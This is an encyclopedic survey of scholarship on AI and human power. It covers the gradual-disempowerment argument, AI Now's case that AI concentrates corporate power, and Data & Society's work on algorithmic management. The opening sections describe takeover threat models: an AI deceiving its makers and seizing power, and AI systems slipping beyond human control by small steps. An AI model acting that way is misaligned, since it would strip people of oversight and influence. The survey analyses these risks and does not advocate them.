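# Sociotechnical and political-economy scholarship on AI and human disempowerment

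## Gradual disempowerment and the scholars outside AI safety who study power

Gradual disempowerment is the lasting loss of human influence over society's main systems as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces people in them step by step, without a sudden takeover. The idea comes from AI safety, a research field aimed at preventing severe harm from advanced AI. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues described the idea under that name in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025).

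Other scholars had studied for decades how technologies move power from some people to others. They work in law schools, sociology and economics departments, and small independent institutes, and most do not consider themselves part of AI safety. They study many of the same developments as AI safety researchers, such as firms shedding workers and governments automating their offices, but often interpret them differently.

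### The argument in six steps

Most earlier writing on catastrophic AI risk dealt with one of two scenarios. In one, people misuse AI, for example to build a biological weapon. In the other, an AI system with goals of its own deceives its makers and then seizes power. Kulveit and colleagues describe a route to disaster in which no AI system rebels and no sudden jump in ability occurs. Their argument has six steps:

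1. Governments, economies and other large systems respond to what people do, and broadly they produce outcomes that people want. Nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People keep these systems in line partly by steering them on purpose and partly, without trying, because the systems rely on human labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to rely less on people, both kinds of influence weaken, and outcomes may drift away from what people want.
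4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may chase those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems feed into one another, so a failure in one can worsen the others. A rich company can buy influence over regulation and use the regulation to get richer.
6. If the drift goes far enough, and in several systems together, people end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, possibly even to keep themselves alive. That would be an existential catastrophe, a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

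Much of this is ordinary social science. The unusual claim is that institutions have stayed tolerable mostly because they rely on people. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate this with a cup of coffee. A person in a rich country can reliably buy one because farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas make that possible, mostly out of self-interest. None of them has to care about the drinker. They serve the drinker because he or she has money, mainly from being able to do work that somebody will pay for.

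Implicit alignment is this tendency of economies and states to serve people because they depend on human labour and thought, without anyone voting for it or managing it. Explicit control is deliberate steering by people through votes, strikes, regulation and purchases, as when customers boycott a coffee brand or baristas walk out. Kulveit and colleagues think implicit alignment matters more, and that it is harder to appreciate because nobody has ever lived without it. By their figures, consumers account for around 70% of spending in the United States, and workers receive around 60% of output.

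If AI systems grow, ship and serve coffee more cheaply than workers do, money by default stops flowing mainly to workers, and producers have less and less reason to care what former workers would like to drink. Explicit control also weakens, because strikes have little force when software can do the strikers' jobs, as do boycotts when the boycotters have little to spend. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to other work. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to differ because it could take over the other work too. Most of the later steps in their argument depend on this forecast about what AI will be able to do.

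"Gradual Disempowerment" applies the same reasoning to states and to culture. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army and the police, and a soldier or a clerk can refuse an order. A government that lives on taxes from AI profits and keeps order with machines has fewer reasons to listen to the public. The paper's nearest historical case is the rentier state, which draws its income from something like oil and so depends less on its citizens. In culture, ideas have always needed human hosts, so an ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them. But AI systems could in principle create such an ideology and pass it on among themselves.

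### What it means for a society to be aligned

In AI safety, "alignment" usually describes whether an AI system pursues the goals that its designers or users intend. Kulveit and colleagues extend the term to whole societies, defining it as "the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want", individually or collectively. They argue that societies have kept a minimum of this alignment because even terrible regimes needed people, which left people some influence, and because regimes that failed to support basic human needs eventually collapsed. They do not claim that present institutions satisfy people completely, and they decline to argue that these institutions are ethical or just. They note that markets sustain human trafficking, that states have revoked rights and seized property, and that the coffee trade has market failures.

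This disclaimer addresses an easy objection but not a harder one, which is that "what humans want" does not specify whose wants count when people want incompatible things. A plantation worked by slaves depends on human labour as completely as any economy could, yet it gives the labourers almost nothing they want. An economy can therefore depend on people while treating most of them very badly, and an average over all humans can hide this. Scholars of power outside AI safety tend to begin with how these outcomes are distributed among people.

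### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues use the term "relative disempowerment" for a situation in which people keep or even increase their wealth while their share of economic influence shrinks. People might live off investments, government transfers or a universal basic income in an economy that grows fast by every usual measure, while more and more of its activity serves ends that no human chose. Elections might continue while politicians turn to AI systems for advice on which laws to pass, how to draft them and what the existing law is. Kulveit and colleagues compare the effect on culture to the position of many Indigenous peoples of North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before but whose cultures remain at the margins of modern states.

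Absolute disempowerment means that people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich. AI systems might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Supply chains for things that only humans need might decline because hardly anyone with purchasing power wants those things. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in this position to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence.

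Relative disempowerment is much less obviously a catastrophe. A person could be comfortable and safe with no say in how the economy runs, and most people who have ever lived had no such say and less comfort. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that humanity as a whole would lose the ability to direct resources towards ends of its own choosing, and that this would be an enormous loss even if nobody's standard of living fell. How persuasive this is depends on how much a reader values collective self-direction apart from welfare. It is easier to agree on the danger that relative disempowerment becomes absolute, since people without influence would have few means to stop it.

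Kulveit and colleagues cite a related account by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. In 2024 she described an "accumulative" existential risk, in which harms caused by AI, such as severe vulnerabilities and the erosion of political and economic structures, build up and weaken a society's resilience until a triggering event causes irreversible collapse. Gradual disempowerment differs in that it doesn't require a triggering event.

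### Why people might not notice and stop it

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would not necessarily notice gradual disempowerment and coordinate against it. They say more about why people would fail to stop the process than about why they would fail to notice it.

They argue that people might not notice the change, mainly because growth could mask it. They include a simplified model, inspired by simulations by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which wages rise early in automation and then collapse before machines have taken over every task. If wages followed that path, several good years for workers would be weak evidence that nothing was wrong.

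"Gradual Disempowerment" argues first that competition makes the process hard to stop. A company that insists on human oversight of every decision loses ground to one that does not, and a state that keeps humans in charge of its defence or economy falls behind its rivals. This can happen without anyone planning it. People may also look to one system to correct another, for example by using the state to protect human jobs, but companies that profit from replacing workers can spend part of that profit on influencing the state through lobbying and public opinion. The paper cites the tobacco industry as an example, which is slightly awkward because many governments did eventually restrict smoking, after decades of delay. A defender of the argument could answer that governments still needed the voters and taxpayers who pressed for those restrictions.

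Their best point is that redistribution, the standard answer to automation, may weaken the people it supports. Suppose a government taxes AI profits and pays every citizen an income. People can then buy food, but the state no longer needs their taxes and they badly need its payments, which gives the state leverage over them. But the claim that a state will stop listening to its citizens once it doesn't need their taxes is empirical, and evidence from rentier states alone cannot establish it.

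Kulveit and colleagues believe that people can still intervene, and they propose ways to measure the loss of human influence, such as tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems. They acknowledge that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent this loss, and they argue that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough. They use history and analogy to support the chain of mechanisms they describe, but they do not measure how far along it any society has gone.

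### Sociotechnical research and political economy

Many scholars outside AI safety describe their work as sociotechnical, meaning that they study a technology together with the people, organisations and rules through which it works. *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy* (Chen and Metcalf, 2024) traces the word to the Tavistock Institute, a research and consulting body that British sociologists set up after the Second World War. One of its first clients owned a large coal mine and had brought in big new machines. The machines should have raised output per worker substantially, but the miners were unhappy and slowed down, and the gains vanished.

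The Tavistock researchers watched and interviewed the miners. Under the old method, small, stable teams each worked their own tunnel and were paid by weight, so a team could see at once how well it had done and try to beat its neighbours. The machines needed many men working together, merged everyone's output into one anonymous figure, and made the old team skills useless. The researchers concluded that nobody could repair the mine's performance by looking at only the machinery or only the miners, and they called the combination a "socio-technical system".

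The owner in this story had reason to pay sociologists because the mine still needed miners, and unhappy miners cost money. If the mine had run without them, the same machines would have produced the gains expected on paper, and no one would have asked the former miners anything.

Sociologists of science later took up the term "sociotechnical" for a broader purpose. Wiebe Bijker, for instance, used the history of the bicycle to study why some designs survived, and found that disputes over how freely women should travel had helped shape its design. Chen and Metcalf complain that the term has since become vague, with officials leaving it undefined and others using it to mean "ethical" or "too hard". They want to restore it as a method for explaining why a technology succeeds or fails in use. In practice, this extends developers' responsibility for a product beyond its release.

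Singh (2024), in *How to Think Like a Sociotechnical Researcher*, argues that every technical system embodies choices by the people who build and use it, often in ways that disadvantage someone, and that researchers should therefore challenge claims that AI is inevitable. He is criticizing technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. Kulveit and colleagues attribute the pressure towards disempowerment to competition among firms and states, so they are not determinists in this simple sense. But they draw on the political scientist Allan Dafoe, who argued in 2015 that economic and military competition constrains large-scale outcomes even where individuals are free, for a while, to choose otherwise. If Dafoe is right, the choices Singh describes are real but may have little effect on those outcomes.

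Political economy is the study of how economic arrangements and political power shape each other. It has become a movement among lawyers, with its own literature. In *Where is the Political Economy?*, Harris, Kapczynski and Zatz argue that state law creates and maintains markets, and that political institutions and social norms surround them. They reject the view that the economy runs itself until the state interferes. *Building a Law-and-Political-Economy Framework* (2020), an article in the Yale Law Journal, argues that legal ideas such as market efficiency and neutrality have hidden important kinds of power and bred scepticism about democratic politics.

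In the coffee example, Kulveit and colleagues ask whether the drinker will still have money. A political economist would also ask who wrote the rules on land, contracts and unions that decide how the farmer, the shipper and the café chain divide the price of the cup. Kulveit and colleagues list property rights and contract law among the ways states shape economies, but their argument relies little on them. Scholars of law and political economy think these rules create power, and that people could reshape that power by changing them.

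### Three institutes

Several of the best-known critics of the AI industry founded or work at three American institutes. Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker launched one of them, the AI Now Institute at New York University, on 15 November 2017. According to NYU Tandon's *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches*, Crawford was then also a researcher at Microsoft and Whittaker led a research group at Google, and the institute's first agenda covered civil rights, biased data, safety and infrastructure, and labour and automation.

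The AI Now Institute currently focuses on the companies themselves and lists the "consolidation of power in very few companies" among the trends it wants to reverse. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West direct the institute, which has been independent since mid-2022 and accepts no corporate donations. Its staff write policy research and present it to lawmakers, as Aashna Agarwal did before the New York City Council in October 2026. They are critical of some of the AI safety field. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist, distinguishes real safety concerns from what the institute calls "unsubstantiated extinction claims".

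Data & Society is older. Its founder, the Microsoft researcher danah boyd, had the idea for it in 2013, and it launched publicly in 2014 and had about forty staff by 2022 (Data & Society, 2022). Chen, Metcalf and Singh did the work described above at Data & Society. Its researchers study the social, political and economic effects of data-centric technologies, automation and AI, and other staff bring the findings to policy debates and a network of outside collaborators. It says its work puts people, communities and the environment ahead of technological determinism.

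Timnit Gebru launched the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) on 2 December 2021, a year after her departure from Google, where she had co-led the Ethical AI team. DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021) describes that departure as an ouster. She wanted a place for AI research free from the influence of large technology companies, and the Ford and MacArthur foundations were among its funders. DAIR builds technology as well as criticising it. The MacArthur Foundation's *Building a More Equitable AI Design for Underrepresented Languages* describes its work with underserved communities and language groups, whose members help design and govern AI systems for their regions. At the launch, Gebru objected that people had raised AI to a "superhuman level" and so believed it was inevitable and beyond control. *Gradual Disempowerment*, which appeared three years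 later, describes a scenario in which AI does slip beyond control, through small and mostly voluntary steps.

The two bodies of work differ on who loses power, and to whom. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, humanity loses power, eventually including the politicians and executives who approved each step, and much of it goes to AI systems, some of which may effectively own themselves. They acknowledge that the existing debate is mostly about a small group of people gaining power, and ask readers to consider this other possibility as well. In most work by scholars outside AI safety, particular people lose power, such as workers supervised by software or communities with no say in the systems used on them, and the companies and public agencies that own or run those systems gain it. Both accounts could be true of the same firm, if its owners gained power over their workers while handing decisions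 to software that they could no longer follow. The remedies still differ. Breaking up companies, taxing them or organising their workers addresses the underlying problem if owners take the power, but a change of owner may not help much if AI systems take it.

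## AI Now and the case that AI concentrates corporate power

Researchers at the AI Now Institute have made the fullest case among scholars who think owners take the power. They hold that AI's main effect so far is power concentration, the gathering of decisive influence in a few firms, states or people. Most of the firms they have in mind were already dominant: Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta. These companies gain because anyone who wants to build or sell AI needs things they own. The argument does not require the products to be good. A hospital that buys a poor chatbot still pays for the servers behind it, and its patients still have no say in the purchase.

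### From *Confronting Tech Power* to *Artificial Power*

Kak and Myers West (2023) made this argument in *Confronting Tech Power*, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. They wrote that Big Tech had three advantages: more data about people's behaviour than anyone else, ownership of the computing power that AI needs, and a US government reluctant to restrain firms it had come to see as strategic assets against China. They called AI start-ups "barnacles on the hull of Big Tech" because they rented its servers and competed to sell themselves to it. As one example, they cited Microsoft's threat to restrict access to Bing search data for customers who were developing potential rivals to GPT-4.

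Brennan, Kak and Myers West returned to the claim in *Artificial Power* (June 2025). They write that the market looked open at the start of 2023, with challengers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Stability AI and Inflection AI. Two years later, the main players were Microsoft, Google, Meta, Elon Musk's xAI, OpenAI (backed by Microsoft) and Anthropic (backed by Amazon and Google). Inflection's chief executive had left to run Microsoft's AI products.

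Brennan and colleagues wrote the 2025 report for movements that oppose oligarchy and corporate consolidation, whereas the 2023 report mostly offered an agenda for policymakers. They think technology executives now use AI to justify remaking the state and the economy, for example by breaking up parts of the US federal government and redirecting energy supplies towards data centres. They also treat talk of imminent human-level AI as a story that benefits the companies that tell it.

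AI Now now also argues that the industry is weaker than it looks and that its power is "vastly inflated, contingent, and poised for disruption". OpenAI had lost $5 billion while investors valued it at $300 billion, and AI Now saw no profitable use for the technology in prospect. Part of this argument is out of date. *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (The Business Times, August 2026) describes a company with large revenue, though that doesn't mean it is profitable, and the bubble could still burst.

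Brennan and colleagues support their claim that AI concentrates power with more than a decade of cases in areas such as banking, hiring, criminal justice and immigration enforcement. Typically, an institution adopts an automated system, and the people it judges can neither see how the system works nor contest the result. The cases are real, but they were chosen to show harm, so they can't be used to estimate how often AI leaves ordinary people better off. The complaint that AI is mostly used "on us, not by us" describes automated decisions in a benefits office much better than it describes ChatGPT, which people choose to use.

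### Chips, clouds and investment deals

Developers train an AI model by running enormous quantities of text and images through specialised chips, and every answer the finished model gives takes further computing. Few developers own enough chips for this, so most rent them from cloud companies, which run data centres.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate cloud computing. Jacobin's *The Cloud Cartel Has Created a Global Rentier Economy* (2026) puts their combined share of the global public cloud market at around 65%, and adds that most companies and even states that tried to avoid them have given up because of the cost and the risk of falling behind. A year earlier, Kim and Widder (2025) put the share at two thirds in *Big Cloud is Building Power Via Pervasive Investments*. The AI boom has made this market much bigger but, if the two figures are comparable, has not raised the three firms'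 combined share.

Customers find it hard to leave a cloud provider. The Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, found techniques among the big three including opaque pricing, charging customers different prices for the same service, and needless obstacles to switching (The Nation, 2025). New cloud companies do not necessarily free customers from dependence on the big three. The AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose*, a chapter of the 2025 report, describes CoreWeave, a cloud start-up in which the chipmaker Nvidia has invested. CoreWeave's filings before it went public showed that it was heavily in debt and depended almost entirely on Microsoft and other companies it was trying to compete with.

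Investment deals tie AI developers to cloud providers more tightly than an ordinary rental would. Microsoft gave OpenAI computing at a fraction of the usual cost, and in return OpenAI committed to spend billions of dollars on Microsoft's cloud and give Microsoft a share of its future revenue. Some of the investor's money therefore comes back as cloud fees. Anthropic made deals with Google and Amazon, and the French developer Mistral with Microsoft. In 2023, large technology companies supplied two thirds of all investment in generative AI.

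The AI Now Institute noted that by 2025 Microsoft had given up its exclusive partnership with OpenAI but kept 20% of OpenAI's revenue, access to its intellectual property, and exclusive hosting of the service through which other businesses use OpenAI's models. Microsoft has since lost the exclusive hosting. OpenAI (September 2026) announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that it would sell its flagship model through Amazon's cloud as well as Microsoft's. OpenAI still needs the big cloud companies, but it can now make them compete for its business.

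The cost of AI infrastructure keeps most would-be rivals out. Large technology companies spent more than $180 billion on data centres and infrastructure in 2024, by the AI Now Institute's count, and four of them expected to spend $300 billion in 2025. Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion*, reported that those companies planned to spend 77% more in 2026 than in the previous year. That figure covers all capital spending, so it is not strictly comparable with the earlier two, but spending is clearly rising.

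AI Now's researchers argue that these firms win even if demand for AI collapses. Large electricity customers sign contracts that last two years on average and set low minimum charges, so utilities and their other customers could end up paying for power plants that nobody needs. The firms could also cancel leases or put the buildings to other uses. This argument goes too far, because the researchers concede in the same chapter that facilities designed for AI chips are hard to convert, and a company that had to write off several hundred billion dollars of them would not have won.

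### Data and existing customers

The data advantage looks weaker now than it did in 2023. OpenAI and Anthropic built leading models largely from text on the public web, without a search engine or social network of their own.

The argument is stronger on access to customers. A US federal court found in 2024 that Google held an illegal monopoly in search, and Google has built its Gemini model into search results, where it reaches millions of people who never chose it. Microsoft adds its Copilot assistant to office software that companies already use. This advantage extends to public bodies. Deloitte, a consultancy with many government contracts, has a partnership with Google's cloud, and the AI Now Institute points out that Gemini would be the easiest model for Deloitte to supply to those governments.

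Stock markets provided some support for this in January 2025, when investors learned that the Chinese start-up DeepSeek had built a model comparable to OpenAI's latest at a fraction of the computing cost. Nvidia's shares fell by nearly 17% in a day, while those of Amazon, Meta and Apple rose. Investors apparently thought that cheap models would help the companies that already had the customers, though one day of trading is weak evidence of anything beyond their expectations.

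Brennan and colleagues draw a similar lesson from the Google case, in which OpenAI offered to buy the Chrome browser if the court forced Google to sell it. They take the offer as a sign that start-ups cannot reach the public without Big Tech's infrastructure. But ChatGPT had found its huge audience mostly through its own website and app. In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta declined to order the sale, partly because he thought AI companies were better placed to compete with Google than almost any search firm had been in decades.

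### Who pays for research and who shapes policy

In *The Steep Cost of Capture*, AI Now co-founder Meredith Whittaker (2021) argued that the celebrated AI advances of the previous decade came from concentrated data and computing power, not from fundamental scientific breakthroughs. Universities that wanted to work on this kind of AI had to depend on the companies that owned those resources, which gave the companies influence over what the public could learn about AI while they were selling it. Whittaker compared this to the Cold War, when the American military's dominance shaped what academics produced and led to punishment for those who objected.

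Biometric Update's *Big Tech control over AI research* summarises some of her examples. Her history begins in 2012 with AlexNet, an image-recognition program whose success showed that more data and faster chips could greatly improve the results of an existing method. Companies later sponsored doctoral programmes and opened offices on campus, and Amazon partnered with the US National Science Foundation to define "fairness".

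Whittaker's claim about breakthroughs goes too far. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was an advance in technique, but Google researchers invented it, which tends to support her point about who controls the field. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI research* also finds that a few large companies hold the necessary resources, and proposes public computing platforms, public data and direct support for academics. In an essay for the OECD, Mateos-Garcia describes a more benign side of industry's involvement, in which companies have released useful methods and free software, and ideas have moved from public laboratories into industry much as research funders hope.

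Companies can also capture the researchers who critique AI. Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) studied the leading academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing. Their main case was a 2021 paper that audited software for screening job candidates. They compare the situation with medicine, where people have long understood the conflict of interest when a company pays to have its own product evaluated. They also argue that the conference neglects the people algorithmic systems harm most.

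*US Big Tech and the US Government* (2026), from the British think tank Common Wealth, gives a detailed history of the ties between the big technology firms and the government. In 2018 the United States set up a National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, chaired it, and executives from Google, Microsoft and Amazon were members. The commission recommended that the state pay for much more AI research and that firms and universities carry it out. A later task force on computing for researchers suggested that Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's clouds could supply some of the computing.

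Common Wealth argues that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI did roughly what the companies had lobbied for, since it mainly regulated harmful uses and did not make developers disclose their training data. This is a little unfair to the order, which also required developers of the most powerful models to report safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Common Wealth calls the government and the companies "frenemies" because each strengthens the other and at times turns on it.

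Lobbying is easier to trace in the states. Virginia has the world's largest cluster of data centres, and in January 2025 legislators there introduced several bills on oversight of the industry and on who pays for its power. A political committee with ties to the industry's lobby group gave state lawmakers over $100,000. According to the AI Now Institute, the legislature passed only one of the bills, which would only have allowed studies of the effects on water and farmland, and the governor vetoed it. This doesn't prove that the money changed votes. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) try to make such claims more systematic by classifying the ways the industry influences regulation.

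### What "open" AI leaves closed

Open models are the obvious way to counter this concentration of power. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers set during training, anyone with suitable machines can run or modify the model. Many people hope open models will do for AI what open-source software did for the internet.

David Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker examined that hope in *Open (For Business)* (2023), and *Nature* published a revised version the next year. They break an AI system into its parts: the model, the data, the labour that prepares the data, the software tools and the computing power. A company can call its system open after publishing only some of these. Meta released the weights of its Llama 2 model but not the training data, and its licence required the largest rivals to ask permission. Widder and his co-authors accept that openness can let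 outsiders inspect a model, reuse it and build on it, but they deny that it redistributes power by itself, because a person who downloads free weights still needs chips to run them. The sponsor often benefits too. Google created TensorFlow and Meta created PyTorch, the two best-known free tools for building models, and outsiders who use them produce work that fits easily into those companies' own systems.

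In October 2024, the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open-source software, tried to settle what "open source" means for AI. Paris, Moon and Guo (2025) explain that its definition requires code, parameters and "data information", and that people must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The definition does not require the data itself, so even a system that meets it may be impossible to rebuild from scratch.

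The critique is convincing about training but less convincing about the use of finished models. A government that keeps a copy of an open-weight model can run it on its own machines, and nobody can raise the price or withdraw access. This gives the government a modest independence that customers of closed models lack.

### Intellectual monopoly

In *From global value chains to corporate production and innovation systems*, Cecilia Rikap, an economist at University College London, describes leading corporations as intellectual monopolies, whose power comes from systematically concentrating knowledge and turning it into intangible assets. Universities, suppliers and start-ups do much of the work of innovation, and the monopoly combines their results with knowledge that only it has. Other organisations must then fit their plans around the monopoly, which extends its planning and control well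 beyond what it legally owns.

Her best-known figures compare co-authored papers with co-owned patents. Until 2019, Google, Amazon and Microsoft wrote between 78% and 87% of their scientific publications with outside co-authors, mostly at universities, but shared ownership of only 0.1% to 0.3% of their patents, according to Social Europe's *Intellectual monopoly capitalism*. *Big Tech knowledge predation and the implications for development* interprets this kind of gap as predation. The gap could also arise simply because companies study basic questions with academics and patent products they developed alone.

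Rikap argues in *Intellectual monopolization* that cloud companies extend this power by selling their services as black boxes, so customers use the technology for years without learning how to do without it. Common Wealth distinguishes two kinds of income that the companies earn as a result. The first is a rent on knowledge and data that people around the world helped create. The second is similar to rent on city land, and everyone who stores and processes data on the clouds pays it.

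Rikap also argues that the entry of many new AI companies is compatible with concentrated power. Economists in the tradition of Joseph Schumpeter distinguish industries in which newcomers keep displacing incumbents from those in which large incumbents do most of the innovating. Rikap (2024), in *Intellectual monopolies as a new pattern of innovation and technological regime*, adds a third pattern, in which giants persist while small firms enter and leave at a high rate, with evidence from pharmaceuticals and information technology. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Antitrust Policy and Artificial Intelligence* applies this pattern to AI, describing a "stable core" with a turbulent periphery. On this view, both failed and successful start-ups do unpaid exploration for the core, which captures much of the value of whatever they discover.

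### The economics of concentration

Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra use ordinary economics to raise a similar worry in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) and *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024). Both papers analyse the market for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products build on. Training a model costs a great deal, but each answer afterwards costs little, so the average cost per answer falls as the number of answers grows. For example, a hypothetical model that costs $1 billion to train and one cent per answer to run would cost an average of 11 cents per answer over 10 billion answers, and 2 cents over 100 billion. The company with the most customers can therefore undercut everyone else. Because one model can draft contracts, write code and tutor children, this advantage extends to many markets.

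Korinek and Vipra identify two dangers in particular. The market might tip, so that one company's lead reinforces itself until nobody can catch up, or companies might use control of one stage, such as computing or office software, to dominate the next. But they describe current competition among developers as fierce and think policy could still check the tendency toward concentration, whereas AI Now's researchers treat concentration as already established.

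The formula also leaves out how long a model's lead lasts. Scale still helps, but if rivals match the model within months, its owner must spend F again on a better one before the old one has paid for itself.

### Does competition refute the claim?

Among AI developers, leads have been short-lived. On 7 September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 were tied at 53 points in the ranking by Artificial Analysis, a company that combines models' results on standard tests (*Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3*). Before the end of the month, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. Open-weight models score lower, and Xiaomi claims 46.3 for the strongest of them (SiliconANGLE, *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*, September 2026). Incumbency alone does not easily explain which companies lead, since OpenAI and Anthropic are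 both well over a decade younger than Google, and Amazon and Microsoft, despite their data centres, mostly sell leading models made by other companies.

AI models have also become cheaper, and the AI Now Institute accepts that they are becoming commodities. But it argues that cheap models do not hurt the companies that own the clouds. It cites Jevons paradox, the observation that making a resource cheaper to use can increase total consumption of it. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, predicted this effect after DeepSeek's release. The institute adds that developing more advanced models still takes vast computing power, and that DeepSeek probably trained its model partly on the output of OpenAI's models.

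The point about DeepSeek's training also counts against the claim that AI concentrates corporate power. If a rival can copy much of an expensive model by studying its answers, that model is a poor basis for a monopoly. The Jevons argument shows that cloud companies may sell more computing, but it can't show that they will keep their margins or their control over customers, which they would need to hold power.

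Rikap makes the stronger reply, that developers can overtake one another endlessly while they all depend on the same cloud providers. This is largely true of OpenAI and Anthropic. xAI is an exception because it built its own giant data centre in Memphis, but its owner is the richest man in the world, so it is weak evidence that power is spreading. But almost any evidence can be made to fit Rikap's reply. Its defenders can take a start-up's failure as a sign of the incumbents' strength, and they can take its success the same way if the incumbents funded it. The claim is testable only if they say what would count against it, such as a sustained fall in the three firms' share of the cloud market or developers keeping most of the profit from AI. The three firms' share has not fallen, though OpenAI's freedom to sell through Amazon is a small piece of evidence that their bargaining power has weakened.

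Even a thoroughly competitive market would not resolve AI Now's deeper complaint, because a benefits claimant would still have no say in whether an office automates her case, however many suppliers the office could choose from. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that competition pushes companies to remove people from decisions, so a policy that broke up the cloud giants could disperse corporate power while speeding up that process.

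## Data and Society and the study of people managed by algorithms

AI Now's researchers mostly study the firms that sell AI. Researchers at Data & Society have focused more on what happens when software is introduced into courts, hospitals and lorry cabs. Their findings matter for the argument about gradual disempowerment because most of the people they study still have their jobs.

### Five abstraction traps

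Computer scientists make problems manageable through abstraction. They describe a system by what goes into it and what comes out, and they ignore the rest. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, argued that this habit misleads people who try to build fair software, because fairness is a property of a whole court or workplace and not of the program inside it. They named five traps:

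- Framing: leaving out part of the system that determines whether the outcome is fair, such as the judge who reads a program's advice.
- Portability: moving a tool from one setting to another where its assumptions fail.
- Formalism: reducing fairness to a formula, although it also depends on procedure and context, and people dispute what it means.
- Ripple effect: overlooking how a new tool changes the behaviour and values of the organisation that adopts it.
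- Solutionism: never asking whether the best answer involves technology at all.

Their main example of the framing trap is the risk score that many American judges see before deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. The score estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a court date. Its developers might guarantee that, at given thresholds for low, medium and high risk, the treatment of racial groups will differ by no more than a few per cent. But the program only produces a score, and the judge decides who goes to jail.

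Suppose the program labels 30 out of every 100 defendants high risk among both Black and white people. If a judge detains all the high-risk Black defendants but only half of the high-risk white ones, 30 in 100 Black defendants go to jail compared with 15 in 100 white defendants, even though the guarantee still holds for the program. To make a guarantee about the court, the developers would have to study how judges respond to scores.

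Selbst and colleagues admit that nobody can model everything around a tool, and they advise including at least one technical and one social element. The advice is sensible but vague, and two teams could follow it and reach opposite verdicts on the same program. They also accept that judges were biased before risk scores existed, so the failure of a score's fairness guarantee does not show that a court would be fairer without the score.

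The ripple effect is the trap that bears most directly on power. Selbst and colleagues borrow the term "reinforcement politics" for how groups use a new technology to strengthen the position they already have, typically when managers buy software to monitor subordinates. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) applied the traps to AI safety and criticized the field for considering ripple effects only "in a narrowly formal manner". This criticism applies much less to *Gradual Disempowerment*, which is almost entirely about what happens to institutions once AI enters them.

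### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) applied the term to people who have little control over an automated system but take the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447. In 2009, ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and a pilot pulled the nose up, which stalled the plane. It hit the ocean a little over four minutes after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion.

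Elish points to the plane's design, which kept each pilot from feeling what the other was doing with his control stick. Once the nose was pointing up steeply enough, the computer rejected its own readings and the stall warning stopped, so lowering the nose, the correct move, set the warning off again. The two junior pilots had flown mostly in Airbus planes, where pilots spend more time monitoring than flying. Airbus already knew the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this plane. American rules nevertheless make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, however much of the flying the software does. Elish accepts that automation has made air travel safer overall.

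Her more recent case is the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Uber's software failed to recognise the woman as a pedestrian, and the car's built-in emergency braking, which would probably have stopped it in time, was off whenever Uber's software was driving. Within days the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation, while prosecutors did not charge the company. She bore some of the blame, since she had been streaming a television show on her phone. But her job was to watch a machine that rarely required intervention and to take over in an instant, which decades of research show people do badly.

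Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer. The technicians had no way of seeing the fault, and investigators had traced it to the manufacturer before the story became public. The case suggests that an operator is more likely to be made a scapegoat soon after a public disaster, when the operator was visibly at the controls. Elish studied only a few famous accidents, so her work can't show how often this happens, and it covers public blame rather than legal liability.

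The idea creates a problem for Kulveit and colleagues' proposal to measure gradual disempowerment by counting the corporate decisions that AI systems make. If a company keeps a manager to approve whatever the software recommends, it will record the decisions as human, and the manager can be blamed for the bad ones.

### Monitoring, scoring and assigning work

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor and price work and to discipline workers. It starts with monitoring, because the software needs data on what workers do.

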